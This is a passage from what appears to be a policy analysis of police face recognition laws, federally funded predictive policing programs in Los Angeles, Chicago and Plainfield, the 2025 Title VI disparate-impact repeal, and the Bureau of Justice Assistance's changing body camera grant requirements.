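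Under Maryland's 2024 law, police may use a face recognition result to establish probable cause or a positive identification only if additional, independently obtainable evidence supports it. Because the rule governs the use of a result as evidence, it should apply even if a private network or a police department in another state ran the search. But a judge can't apply it without knowing that a search took place, and a lenient judge might accept a lineup as independent evidence, which Detroit's settlement doesn't allow. Alabama has a weaker rule, under which a match can't be the sole basis for an arrest or for probable cause.

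Maine prohibits face recognition searches, with exceptions for serious crimes, and Vermont allows them only in cases of child sexual exploitation.

| State | What the law controls | Accuracy and reporting duties | Effect on an outside search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Use by government entities | Testing and an accountability report | Other agencies in the state have the same duties; a private network may not |
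| Maryland | The weight of a result as evidence | The evidence rule sets none | Applies whoever ran the search, if the court learns of it |
| Maine | Which crimes justify a search | The search ban sets none | Agencies in the state can't search for one another outside the exceptions |

Requiring a test is weaker than requiring a minimum score, because an agency can test a poor system and keep using it. Reports have proved more useful, at least in San Francisco, where the police disclosed their four requests in an addendum to a report required by the city's code. Ezeh and colleagues describe the duties that states have created, but not how well police meet them. To find out, a state auditor could start with the requests that agencies send one another, because each request leaves a record at both agencies.

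### The case for letting police ask

The San Francisco officers were investigating violent crimes, including a stabbing and an attack on an elderly man. In the stabbing case, police had also sent three alerts asking officers inside and outside the department whether they recognized the suspect. An officer did, and prosecutors charged the man. A detective may therefore show a suspect's picture to every officer in the region but may not have it run through face recognition software in Daly City. One possible reason for the distinction is that an officer who recognizes a man usually knows him, whereas the software finds whoever looks most like him. That is a reason to require more evidence after a search, but it doesn't by itself justify banning searches.

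According to *Face Value* (Schirm, 2025), the New Orleans television station WDSU reported that Project NOLA had helped police track fugitives, close major cases and prevent violence. Some residents evidently want the cameras, since Project NOLA has placed them at homes as well as businesses. In March 2024, San Francisco voters loosened their city's surveillance rules by passing Proposition E, which lets police use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before they submit a policy for approval. The measure left the city's face recognition ban in place. In July 2026, the Board of Supervisors was set to consider a bill that would further reduce oversight of surveillance technology, according to *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* (Bultman, 2026).

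An exception for serious crimes, with advance approval and a public log, seems a reasonable answer to these arguments. Detectives could request searches openly, and the public would learn how often searches helped. Austin's written rules already include both safeguards in their exception for imminent threats. The main objection is that the limits on exceptions also need enforcing. New Orleans had allowed its officers to use face recognition only for violent crimes and as a last resort, but they still accepted live alerts from a private network for two years, until a newspaper's questions led the department to stop.

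## Predictive policing bought with federal grants

Predictive policing software uses past records to estimate where crime will happen next or who will be involved. The Justice Department helped create the market for it. A law professor wrote in The Conversation in 2024 that predictive policing was just an academic theory until there was money to test it in police departments. By the professor's account, the Justice Department's National Institute of Justice had put $10 million into such projects since 2009.

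Place-based prediction estimates where and when crimes are most likely to occur, usually from the types, times and locations of past crimes. Police then send patrols to those places, hoping that visible officers will deter offenders.

Person-based prediction estimates who is likely to commit a crime or become the victim of one, often using arrest records. Police may then warn those people, watch them more closely or offer them social services.

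Both methods start from the well-established fact that crime clusters. According to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a cautiously favorable overview from July 2026, sending officers to small areas with a lot of crime is among the best-supported strategies in criminology. In Seattle, half of all reported incidents over 14 years happened on 4.5 percent of the city's blocks, according to research cited in The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023). But officers who know a district can find many of those blocks without software, so a police department needs to know how much the software adds. Whether anyone had to find out depended largely on which federal grant paid for the software.

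### Two grants for the same kind of tool

In April 2021 Senator Ron Wyden and seven other members of Congress asked the Justice Department to account for its spending on predictive policing and to say whether the programs reduced crime and whether they amplified bias (Senator Ron Wyden's office (2021)). The department took nine months to reply. It had no "specific records" of how many JAG recipients and subrecipients used predictive policing, according to Gizmodo's *Justice Department Admits*.

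The department did find five cities that had spent JAG money this way: Bellingham in Washington, Temple and Ocala in Florida, and Alhambra and Fremont in California. Their grants ranged from $12,805 to $774,808. The largest may not have bought a prediction tool. The department said it paid for "predictive analytics" software called "PEN Registers", but a pen register is a device that records the phone numbers someone calls.

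The list was probably incomplete. When The Markup asked in 2021 which grantees used federal money for predictive policing, the department named Alhambra and Newark, New Jersey. Only Alhambra appears in both answers. Newark may have used a different grant, but the department clearly had no single list to check.

JAG recipients don't compete for the money, so the Department of Justice had no need to compare their projects. Later in the month of the reply to Congress, the department reminded state grant agencies that recipients have "broad flexibility" in using the money (Department of Justice, 2022). When the money goes through a state, the federal government can't learn what a town bought unless the state asks the town and reports the answer. JAG requires a police department to have a policy before it buys face recognition, but this requirement doesn't cover prediction software.

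The Smart Policing Initiative, a competitive program of the Bureau of Justice Assistance, had much stricter terms. According to the bureau's *Smart Policing* (2009), which announced the first round, a police department had to recruit a research partner, identify a specific crime problem, develop a strategy, and assess and report the results. The bureau would not fund an application that lacked credible ways to measure whether the strategy worked. It capped awards at $300,000 for departments serving fewer than 500,000 people and $500,000 for larger ones.

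| | JAG formula grants | Smart Policing Initiative, 2009 terms |
|---|---|---|
| How a department gets the money | By formula, directly or through the state | By competition |
| Research partner | Not required | Required |
| Plan for measuring results | Not required | No award without one |
| What the Justice Department knew in 2022 | No specific records; five cities found | Projects in Los Angeles, Chicago and Baton Rouge, among others |

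The bureau paid for Smart Policing partly with JAG money, because the JAG statute let the attorney general reserve up to 5 percent for places facing unusual increases in crime. The strict terms therefore depended on the bureau choosing the recipients, not on a separate fund.

Smart Policing's performance measures were weaker than its other terms. To show a reduction in crime, a department compared the number of incidents in the current reporting period with the number in the quarter before the grant. Suppose a city normally has 100 robberies a quarter and applies for help after a quarter with 120. If robberies return to normal, the city can report a 17 percent reduction even if its new program did nothing. None of the measures for police departments counted stops, complaints or mistaken arrests. The research partner could look at these, but only if the partner or the department thought of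 it.

### Los Angeles: the evaluator helped design the program

The Los Angeles police launched Operation LASER in 2011 as a Smart Policing project. The bureau gave the department $499,959 for it in 2009 and $400,000 in 2014. The fullest account of what the money bought is the *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), which the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General wrote for the commission, the civilian board that oversees the police.

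LASER had a place-based part, which marked zones with a lot of gun crime for extra patrols, and a person-based part, the Chronic Offender Program. The program scored people using simple arithmetic that could have been done on paper. Analysts originally gave people five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, a past arrest with a handgun, and a violent crime on their record. They added a point for every "quality police contact" in the previous two years, which in practice meant a field interview that involved a gun. The 12 people with the most points in each police area went on a list, and officers were supposed to follow up with them.

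The city met the requirement for a research partner by hiring Justice & Security Strategies. The company helped design LASER, received about $413,000 of the roughly $900,000 spent, and then evaluated the program. It reported that homicides in Newton, the pilot area, fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012, and that violent crime fell significantly there but not in 18 comparison areas. The comparison makes this better evidence than a before-and-after count, but the evaluation covered only one area in the program's first year or so, and the evaluator was not independent. The police later expanded LASER to 16 of the city's 21 areas. The inspector general knew of no further studies.

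By 2018, areas were running the program in very different ways. The inspector general's staff visited eight of them and found that two did not use the point system and five took informal referrals from officers. The database held 637 people, of whom 112 had zero points. Among those with detailed scores, 44 percent had at most one arrest for a violent crime.

A legal safeguard had also weakened between police headquarters and stations in the same city. In 2011 the City Attorney's Office approved a warning for the bulletins that told officers about people on the list. Under the warning, a bulletin alone could not justify a stop or an arrest, much as the lead-only rule limits a face recognition match. Of the 16 areas that gave the inspector general copies of their bulletins, only nine used the approved format with the warning. One area's bulletins advised officers to stop the person.

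The effect of the zones was also hard to judge. Violent crime fell by 5 percent inside them from 2017 to 2018 and by 4 percent outside them. The zones did better than their surroundings in seven of 13 areas, which is about what chance would produce. The records of patrol time were unreliable because as much as a third of the hours recorded in the zones may have come from cars parked at police buildings there. The inspector general advised against drawing strong conclusions about crime from any of these figures.

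Los Angeles also used PredPol, a commercial place-based product, which the company was supplying free by 2019. PredPol had better evidence than LASER. In a field trial published in 2015, with the company's founders among the authors, crime was almost twice as likely to occur in places the algorithm picked as in places police analysts picked. Patrols at the algorithm's locations reduced crime by 7.4 percent, about twice the reduction at the analysts' locations. But those results depended on officers carrying out the patrols, and in January 2019 about 74 percent of recorded visits to PredPol locations lasted less than a minute.

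The police suspended the Chronic Offender Program in August 2018, a month after civil liberties groups and residents raised concerns at a public meeting of the commission. They ended LASER in 2019, after the inspector general's review, and stopped using PredPol in 2020.

### Chicago: the evaluation of an old version

Chicago spent $3.8 million in federal grants on models that predicted who would shoot someone or be shot in the next 18 months. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) describes what went wrong.

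The police began using the models in 2012. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built six versions, and the department hired the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, to evaluate three of them. The evaluator was more independent than in Los Angeles, because RAND had not built the models. The National Institute of Justice's *Predictive Policing Demonstration and Evaluation Program* (2009) had required departments to work with an independent evaluator as a condition of the award.

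When RAND published its evaluation of the first version, the police announced that they were already using the fifth. An extension of the city's 2015 federal funding then specified that the money should pay for an evaluation of versions five and six, but according to the inspector general, nobody evaluated versions two through five. The police used version five for more than two years without independent evidence that it was better than the version RAND had studied, though they could reasonably argue that a newer model might be better.

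The police did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so the scores did not reflect anything that happened in the meantime. By July 2018 almost 400,000 people had a score. The model was supposed to find people at risk of being shot, but it left out shooting victims with no arrest record. It scored everyone the police had arrested in the four years before the calculation, however minor the offense, and counted arrests that had never led to a conviction.

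Few officers knew what the scores meant. About 16 percent of the people with a score in version five were confirmed gang members, but one district commander estimated 95 percent. The department's only training material for commanders described version three. The police also shared scores with the county sheriff, the mayor's office and prosecutors, and staff at these agencies said they had received no guidance on using them. This mattered because people on the list could face harsher charges after a later arrest if the police had formally notified them of their risk.

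The federal grant ended on September 30, 2019, and the police shut the program down on November 1. They had made no plan to pay for it themselves and had never obtained the model from the university. The ACLU of Illinois welcomed the closure but said the police should never have used the databases, given years of public criticism and a study that found them ineffective.

### Whether the evaluations changed anything

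The federal evaluation requirements had little visible effect on either city's decisions. In Los Angeles, the required evaluation was favorable and the police expanded the program. In Chicago, the police had switched to another version before the first evaluation appeared, and they closed the program when the money ran out rather than when the results arrived.

Inspectors general had more influence, at least in Los Angeles. They worked for the city rather than the program, and they examined what officers were doing that year rather than how a pilot had gone. Their public reports also gave critics specific numbers to use. Their share of the credit is uncertain, because both programs had faced protests for years, and both police departments had begun winding down or revising their person-based programs before the final reports came out.

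The evaluation requirement was still useful because Los Angeles and Chicago left records that outsiders could check. For JAG, the Justice Department could not say how many police departments had bought prediction tools or whether the tools worked. A RAND guide that the Justice Department funded in 2013 warned that very few police departments had evaluated their predictions, according to Gizmodo. The guide also warned that targeting individuals would cause more problems than targeting locations, but Chicago went on scoring individuals for six more years.

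The bureau could have strengthened the requirement by barring anyone who designed a program from evaluating it. It could also have withheld part of the money until the department published an evaluation of the version its officers were using. A department that updated its model would then have had a reason to get the new version tested.

### One vendor's accuracy

PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. Reporters later tested its predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey. According to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), fewer than 100 of the 23,631 predictions they examined matched a crime later reported to the police, a success rate of less than half a percent.

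Each prediction covered a type of crime, a police shift of nearly 12 hours and a box of about 500 by 500 feet. The reporters compared the predictions from February 25 to December 18, 2018, with the city's crime reports. They counted a prediction as correct if a crime of that type took place in the box during the shift, and they enlarged the boxes to 600 feet to allow for errors in the addresses. They left out the 129 predictions where a patrol had visited the box, since the officers might have prevented a crime, but including them made no significant difference.

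The software's predictions were correct about 0.6 percent of the time for robberies and aggravated assaults, and 0.1 percent of the time for burglaries.

The headline figure makes the software look somewhat worse than it was. The company made 80 predictions a day, but Plainfield recorded only 336 crimes of the predicted types in the whole period, a little more than one a day. Even if each of those crimes had matched one prediction, the success rate would have been about 1.4 percent. A fairer measure is the share of crimes the software predicted, which was 34 of 336, or 10 percent. The Markup judged this slightly better than throwing darts at a map. Comparing the predictions with the boxes an experienced local officer would have picked would be more useful, but nobody did this in Plainfield.

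The test also covered one small city, and the company had warned another customer, Elgin, Illinois, that the software might not work well in places with little crime. Many victims never go to the police, so some predictions may have been right even though no crime was reported.

Geolitica did not respond to the findings or to repeated requests for comment. SoundThinking, which was taking over Geolitica's customers, said it had not bought the prediction code. A Plainfield police captain said the department had rarely used the software, if at all, and could have spent the money on a mentoring program. The contract cost $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for an extension.

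These results are about a product rather than a grant program, but they show what a city could have learned by comparing a year's predictions with its own crime reports. The comparison doesn't require access to the vendor's code, and a JAG condition could have required it from every buyer using JAG funds.

### The rule that came with every grant

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 did apply to both JAG and Smart Policing. It forbids discrimination on the basis of race, color or national origin in any program that receives federal money. The Bureau of Justice Assistance did not have to add this requirement itself, and recipients sign an assurance that they will comply.

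Until December 2025, the Justice Department's Title VI regulations also barred recipients from using methods that had the effect of discriminating. Under this standard, called disparate-impact liability, an organization can be liable for a policy that falls disproportionately on one group, even without evidence that anyone intended it to.

Predictive policing can easily have such an effect. Suppose two neighborhoods each have 100 burglaries a year, and victims report 50 of them in one and 40 in the other. Software trained on police reports will treat the first neighborhood as having 25 percent more crime and send more patrols there. If officers on those patrols then record more offenses, the gap in the data will grow. The calculation doesn't use race, but federal surveys have found that Black and Latino victims are more likely than white victims to report crimes. An earlier investigation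 of PredPol by The Markup and Gizmodo found that its predictions disproportionately targeted Black, Latino and low-income neighborhoods in most of the places studied. The company disputed the findings and called the data incomplete.

A second study of the Los Angeles trial, however, found no significant difference in the share of minority residents among those arrested when police used the algorithm. But that study measured arrests, and a neighborhood can get many more patrols and stops without a change in who gets arrested.

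In a January 2024 letter published by Senator Ron Wyden's office (2024), Wyden and six other members of Congress asked the department to use Title VI and halt grants for predictive policing until it could ensure that recipients would not use the systems in ways that had a discriminatory impact. They also asked for an inventory of every such grant since 2009, standards of evidence for each product, and regular reviews of recipients, with funding cut off for those who broke the rule. They pointed out that the department's 2022 reply had not indicated any investigation of the cities that had used JAG money. EPIC (2022), a privacy organization, had already raised the missing records with the department in a letter about Title VI.

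The lawmakers also asked the department to examine predictive policing in a report on AI in criminal justice that President Biden had ordered. The department published the report in December 2024. Its advice to police was not binding, and President Trump revoked Biden's order the following month.

### The 2025 repeal

On December 10, 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations. It acted under an executive order that President Trump had signed in April, though it said it would have made the change anyway. The rule took effect on publication, and the department used an exemption for rules about grants to skip prior public comment.

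The department's main legal argument begins with *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), in which the Supreme Court described it as beyond dispute that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination, and ruled that private citizens could not sue under the disparate-impact regulations. In 2024 the Court ruled in another case that a statute has a single best meaning, which agencies can't stretch. The department concluded that it had no authority to forbid conduct that the statute permits. It also argued that recipients afraid of liability for unequal results will start making decisions by race to even them out, which the Constitution generally prohibits.

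The department also argued, on practical grounds, that the regulations confused recipients and raised their costs, and that its own enforcement since 2001 had been "minimal and sporadic".

Defenders of the old rule point out that the Court in *Sandoval* assumed the regulations were valid, and that Congress had told agencies to write rules to carry out the statute. The department had kept a ban on discriminatory effects since 1966. The department replies that a rule forbidding what the statute allows does more than carry the statute out. The department's reading seems the stronger one after 2024, though the Court has not settled the question.

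The policy objection is more persuasive. *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* (Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues, 2025), a client advisory from the law firm Jenner & Block, describes the rule as part of a government-wide effort to roll back civil rights protections. Intentional discrimination is hard to prove in predictive policing. A city that buys patrol software to reduce burglaries has no discriminatory purpose, so a requirement limited to intent will rarely apply, however uneven the patrols become.

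Some protection remains. As the department acknowledged, unequal results can still serve as evidence of intent, alongside evidence such as the history of a decision or a departure from normal procedure. Recipients should still have racial and ethnic data available for the department. Hartz and colleagues point out that state and local laws may also create liability for unequal effects.

The department seems to have hardly ever used the old rule, so the repeal may have changed little in practice. It had just over 100 active Title VI investigations and compliance reviews for fiscal years 2020 through 2024 and made about 21,600 awards over roughly the same period, or about one investigation or review for every 200 awards. It doesn't track how many of the investigations and reviews concerned only disparate impact. Title VI applies by law to every recipient of federal money, but after *Sandoval*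 only the department could enforce the rule against unintentional discrimination. When it didn't act, a resident of an over-patrolled neighborhood could only complain. A future administration could have enforced the old regulations more often, but now it would have to write new ones first.

### Prediction under other names

Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, formerly called ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving its customers to Resource Router, SoundThinking's own patrol product. SoundThinking had already bought HunchLab, another predictive policing product, in 2018.

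These companies mostly sell patrol management, a broader service that can include prediction. In 2022 Geolitica offered the police in San Ramon, California, three packages, and only the most expensive included what it called "automated daily patrol guidance". The other two helped a department map where its officers had been and decide for itself where to patrol. San Ramon bought the cheapest. A city that wants to restrict prediction has to describe what the software does, because a rule about "predictive policing" may not obviously cover a feature called patrol guidance.

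Federal money has also gone to real-time crime centers, which combine camera feeds, license plate readers, gunshot sensors and emergency calls in one place. In a quick count published in The Conversation, the law professor found about $13 million in federal grants for these centers and warned that they could make predictions as a by-product of the data they collect. A department might acquire a prediction tool this way without applying for one.

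The Justice Department is still paying for research. The National Institute of Justice's *NIJ FY25 Research and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Criminal Justice Purposes* offered $2.5 million to study the benefits and risks of AI in areas such as policing, courts and prisons. Applications closed in June 2026. The research could produce better evidence than Los Angeles or Chicago did, but it won't show which departments are using JAG money to buy the tools in the meantime.

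Sometimes the federal government makes the prediction and local police act on it. The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that the Border Patrol was using a network of license plate readers and an algorithm to flag drivers whose routes looked suspicious. Its agents could then alert local police, who stopped the drivers, often for a minor traffic violation. The local officer hasn't bought or run any software, so a city's limits on predictive policing may not apply. The Border Patrol may have to test and monitor the system under OMB's rules for high-impact AI, but a driver who believes the stop was about a broken taillight has no reason to ask whether the agency followed those rules.

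## Body cameras and grants that require a written policy

JAG recipients could buy prediction software without telling the Justice Department how they planned to use it. The Bureau of Justice Assistance was much stricter about body cameras. For several years it withheld most of a department's camera grant until someone outside the department had reviewed its camera policy. A camera that only records isn't an AI system, although vendors now sell AI features to go with it. But the camera program gives some idea of what withholding money and requiring outside review can achieve, and the face recognition condition includes neither.

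The program began in 2015. Its first terms required departments to establish a strong policy framework and training policies before buying cameras, according to the *Body Worn Camera Fact Sheet*. By 2024, the program had funded more than 140,000 cameras and over 680 agencies, according to the Office of Management and Budget.

### How a department unlocked its grant

In fiscal 2017 the process had six steps, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Body-Worn Camera Policy and Implementation Program*, which announced that year's competition:

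1. The department applied against others of a similar size. Those with 25 or fewer officers could request up to $50,000, and those with more than 1,000 could request up to $1 million. Each had to add a 50 percent match, in cash or in kind.
2. It planned how to involve people outside the department, such as prosecutors, defense lawyers, courts and police unions, and developed a strategy for engaging privacy and civil liberties groups.
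3. After winning, it could spend up to 10 percent of the federal money on planning and on drafting a camera policy.
4. It completed the policy scorecard, a list of elements for judging a camera policy, with a training provider that the bureau paid to advise grantees.
5. The bureau released the rest of the money, and the department could buy its cameras.
6. The department trained its officers and administrators, along with staff at other agencies who needed access to the footage. The training provider could help with this too.

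The bureau expected each policy to cover at least camera use, evidence collection, data storage and retention, privacy, accountability and discipline.

A town with 20 officers that won the full $50,000, for example, could spend $5,000 while it worked on its policy, but it could not spend the other $45,000 until it had finished the scorecard. A police chief who wanted the cameras therefore had a strong reason to finish, and the bureau did not have to threaten anyone.

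The bureau also refused to consider applications for reimbursement of cameras a department had already bought. JAG generally allows such reimbursement, so a department that bought early hoping for it risked paying the full cost itself. The bureau used the 10 percent limit in at least one other round, worth $22.5 million, according to Gov1's *BJA Has $22.5M in Bodycams Program Grants*.

### What the reviewers did

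One of the outside reviewers was Justice & Security Strategies, the firm that had helped design Operation LASER in Los Angeles and then evaluated it. At least two of its staff independently reviewed each policy with a modified scorecard, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Review Process*. If a policy fell short on one to five elements, the firm worked with subject experts to help the department fix it. The firm reported receiving 29 policies and reviewing 23. It said it had recommended 18 for approval and was still helping the departments with the other five.

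The firm also helped some departments write their policies, so it may have judged its own work. This matters less than it did in Los Angeles, because the review was meant to get every department to an acceptable policy, and checking whether a policy contains a rule about storing footage leaves less room for bias.

But the counts don't show how much the reviews improved the policies. Eighteen approvals out of 23 could mean the reviewers repaired weak drafts or the standard was easy to meet. Comparing each department's first draft with its approved version would help settle this.

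The reviews also can't show whether funded departments had better policies than others, because they covered only departments that had applied for the money and won it. Those departments may already have cared more than most about having a good policy.

### Compared with a signed promise

JAG recipients that buy body cameras only have to certify their own policies. Under the Office of Justice Programs' *Body-Worn Camera Policy Certification*, an official signs a statement that the agency has developed a camera policy, or has reviewed and updated an existing one. The policy must reinforce the agency's rules and training on the use of force, and address subjects such as evidence, data retention and privacy. This is stricter than the face recognition condition, which requires no signature and lists no practical subjects.

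Reviewing policies before releasing grant money can catch more bad ones than checking a sample later. Suppose 500 departments sign the statement and 100 of them have a poor policy or none. If the Justice Department later checks a random 5 percent, it will review 25 departments and find about five bad policies, leaving 95 in place. If a reviewer instead reads all 500 policies before releasing the money and catches four out of five bad ones, 20 remain. Departments also have a reason to fix their policies quickly, because they are waiting for the money.

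The Bureau of Justice Assistance awarded $3 million for training and technical assistance in fiscal 2023, according to its *Body-Worn Camera Policy and Implementation Program Training and Technical Assistance*. The award, which paid for policy reviews and much more, was about a tenth of the $29 million the bureau offered in camera grants the following year.

The Justice Department tried a broader check in fiscal 2022. To be eligible for its discretionary grants, a state, local or university police agency had to be certified by an approved independent credentialing body or have started the process, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance. This added another outside reviewer, but like the scorecard, it could affect only departments that wanted a competitive grant. The camera program had funded about 680 of the country's roughly 18,000 police agencies.

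### The bureau starts accepting signatures

By fiscal 2024 a department could choose between the scorecard and a self-certification, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *BJA FY24 Body-Worn Camera Policy and Implementation Program* (2024). Departments still had to demonstrate a strong policy framework before they received most of their funds, according to the program's web page that year (Bureau of Justice Assistance), but they could now meet that requirement by signing a self-certification.

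The form that departments signed, the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Body-Worn Camera (BWC) Policy Certification*, has 11 boxes to tick. Three concern consultation and eight concern the policy's content. Most of the eight ask only whether the policy covers a subject, and leave the department to decide what the rule should be:

- The policy must specify when officers have to record, or when they must not. A policy that listed only the situations in which cameras must be off would satisfy this wording.
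- The policy must give direction on telling people that an officer is recording them. A rule that officers need not tell anyone counts.
- The policy must address whether an officer may watch the footage before writing a report about a shooting. Either answer is acceptable.

The form has no box for discipline, supervisors' checks, how long the department keeps footage or when the public may see it. In 2017 the bureau had said every policy should address discipline and retention. The official certifies that the department considered all the listed items "and/or" that the policy addresses all the listed topics, so a careless signer could certify only one of the two.

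The consultation requirement had also weakened. In 2017 departments were supposed to achieve broad community engagement before they deployed cameras. The form requires only that community and advocacy groups "have been made aware" of the cameras, though it does ask departments to consider the views of line officers, supervisors and unions.

As with the face recognition condition, there is a case for leaving the answers to departments, because police chiefs, prosecutors and civil liberties groups disagree about several of these questions, such as whether officers should watch footage before writing a report. But this disagreement doesn't explain why the form omits discipline and supervisors' checks, since it could have included a question about whether the policy addressed them without dictating how.

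The form is also unclear about cases where one agency applies for several. The bureau encouraged such partnerships in 2024 and gave the example of a sheriff's office that requests 70 cameras, 20 of them for three town police departments. The official who signs for the grantee certifies that "my agency" has a policy, so the sheriff could truthfully sign without knowing what the three towns' policies contained. The bureau or its training provider may have asked the towns separately, but the form does not require it.

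### The terms in 2026

The program still exists in 2026, but the scorecard, the outside review and the locked money have disappeared from its published terms.

The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *BJA FY25 Body-Worn Camera Policy and Implementation Program* required departments to submit a final policy "developed or finalized in collaboration with" the training provider. An outsider therefore still had a part in every policy, and the program no longer listed self-certification as an alternative. In August 2026 the bureau dropped the training provider from this requirement. Its *BJA FY 2026 Body-Worn Camera Policy and Implementation Program* requires departments to submit only a copy of their final policy.

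| Fiscal year | Proof of a policy | Role of the training provider | Money locked until then | Total on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Completed scorecard | Takes every department through the scorecard | 90 percent | At least $17 million |
| 2024 | Scorecard or signed certification | Reviews the policy if the department chooses the scorecard | The bulk of the award | $29 million |
| 2025 | Final policy | Helps develop or finalize the policy | None announced | $22.8 million |
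| 2026 | Copy of the final policy | None announced | None announced | $13.2 million |

The bureau can add requirements when it makes an award, so the 2026 grants may still come with a review or a locked share of the money. Its earlier grants continue on their own terms. Awards from fiscal 2024 run for three years from October 2024. Grantees' progress report form still had boxes for scorecard approval and policy certification when the bureau revised it in June 2025.

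There are reasonable arguments for lighter terms. The program is more than ten years old, and many current applicants have had cameras and camera policies for years. The bureau expects to make only 16 awards in 2026, so its own staff could read every policy without paying a contractor. A small department may also struggle to match each federal dollar with one of its own, and a long review adds to the burden.

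The bureau still sets strict requirements in other areas. A state or local government applying in 2026 must certify that it and every subrecipient "at any tier" will comply with two federal laws on sharing information about people's immigration status. Its chief executive or another senior official must sign the certification under penalty of perjury, and the bureau will deny any application without it. According to the form, a false statement can lead to prosecution and to penalties for false claims.

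The camera policy has none of these protections. An applicant has to describe its plan to develop a camera policy, but it can submit the policy after winning the grant, and nobody has to certify that subrecipients have one.

The bureau also gives priority to departments that join or commit to join a 287(g) partnership with ICE. It did not specify whose camera policy applies when an officer with a grant-funded camera works under ICE's supervision.

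The stated purpose of the grants has changed too. In 2017 the bureau wanted cameras to build community trust and make police more accountable. In 2026 it emphasizes evidence for prosecutors, officers' safety and footage that can clear officers of unfounded complaints. Footage of a disputed arrest may serve both sets of aims, but a department that wants footage mainly for prosecutions has less reason to write strong rules about public access.

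Cities can also buy body cameras with other federal money. In June 2026, the Justice Department announced its Model Cities Initiative, a program of almost $300 million for two to four cities. The cities may buy equipment including body cameras, license plate readers and AI systems, according to Stanley (2026) in *Trump Administration Hijacks Police Grants to Leverage Local Police*. He objects that cities must agree to cooperate with the administration's immigration enforcement to get the money. The initiative is more than 20 times the size of the 2026 camera program, and that program's policy requirement would not automatically apply to cameras bought through the initiative.

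In 2021 the Justice Department chose Justice & Security Strategies to run a separate camera grant program for small, rural and tribal police. The organization that runs the program passes federal money on to departments and also trains them, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's notice *BJA FY25 Invited to Apply*, updated in May 2026. This is a promising way to carry a requirement to a small town, because the organization that pays the department also knows something about cameras, while a state grant agency that handles dozens of programs may not.

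### Approved policies change

The scorecard tested a policy once, before the department bought its cameras. *Drivers of Change in BWC Policy*, a paper from the nonprofit research organization CNA, compared the original policies of 160 funded agencies, dating from 2016 to 2021, with their policies in September 2023. It found that 130 agencies, or 81 percent, had changed their policy.

CNA also surveyed 25 agencies about why they had revised their policies. One said the main reason was changes in state law. Others mentioned new camera features, trial and error, and consistency with other police agencies in the area. These are mostly good reasons to revise a policy. The 81 percent figure shows that a review at the time of purchase can go out of date within a few years, but not whether the policies became stronger or weaker. The state laws probably have a more lasting effect, since they apply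 to every department in the state, with or without a grant, and remain in force after the grant ends.

### From a written policy to a recorded encounter

Officers usually have to switch their cameras on, so a department can have an excellent policy and very little footage. The most direct measure of compliance is the activation rate, the share of encounters officers recorded among those the policy required them to record.

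Grantees report twice a year on the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Body-Worn Camera Policy and Implementation Program Performance Measures Questionnaire* (2025). They enter how many cameras they have bought, how many officers they have trained and how many hours the training took. They also answer yes or no to whether they have a tracking or auditing system to make sure officers comply with the camera policy. A department whose system shows that officers record 95 percent of required encounters would give the same answer as one whose system shows 40 percent, because the bureau doesn't ask for the percentage.

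A department could estimate its activation rate by comparing its dispatch records with its recordings. Suppose the policy required officers to record 1,000 calls in one month and the department has footage of 700, a rate of 70 percent. Dispatch records may omit stops that officers began on their own and never reported. If there were 200 of these and officers recorded 60, the true rate would be 760 out of 1,200, or about 63 percent. The estimate is likely to be too high because an officer who wants to hide a stop has a reason to leave the camera off and not report the stop.

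Supervisors' audits can find missing recordings only if they start from a list of encounters. A sergeant who watches five randomly chosen recordings can learn whether the officer was polite or stopped recording too soon, but not whether the officer failed to record other encounters. Suppose the sergeant instead picks five encounters at random from those that required recording and looks for the footage. If the officer records 60 percent of required encounters, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one of the five recordings will be missing. For an officer who records 95 percent, the chance is 23 percent. A few checks a month would therefore soon distinguish officers who sometimes forget from those who routinely leave the camera off.

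Some cameras can also start recording automatically, for example when a patrol car's emergency lights come on, so the officer doesn't have to remember. But nothing triggers the camera during a conversation on a doorstep. For those encounters, a department still depends on training and on consequences for officers who repeatedly fail to record. The most serious gaps in the self-certification form are therefore the missing boxes for discipline and supervisors' checks.

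In its *Single Agency Screening Form* for fiscal 2024, the Bureau of Justice Assistance asked applicants to commit to a plan for regularly assessing how body cameras affected complaints and the use of force. But the form was optional, and the bureau judged applications on the full package rather than on answers on the form. That year the bureau also offered up to three awards of $1 million for projects that used footage for training and constitutional policing, such as monitoring whether officers followed the camera policy. It dropped that award category in 2025.

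Public access to footage has the same reporting problem. Grantees tick one box if they released footage to the media on request and another if they released it to a private citizen, but they don't report how many requests they refused or how long people waited. A department that released one video and refused 50 requests would tick the same boxes as one that released all 51. Some refusals are proper, since footage can show crime victims, children or the inside of someone's home, and the bureau told departments in 2017 to protect the privacy of people in their records. Without the numbers, though, federal officials can't tell a department that protects victims from one that hides misconduct.

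The scorecard worked for the content of written policies, which is what it measured. The grant could also have covered activation rates and refused requests. For example, the bureau could have released 80 percent of the money after the policy review and the last 10 percent after the department reported a year of activation rates. Departments might have exaggerated their figures, so someone would have had to check a sample of encounters against the footage. That would have taken more work than reading a policy, but the training provider was already in contact with every department.

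### Cameras for federal agents

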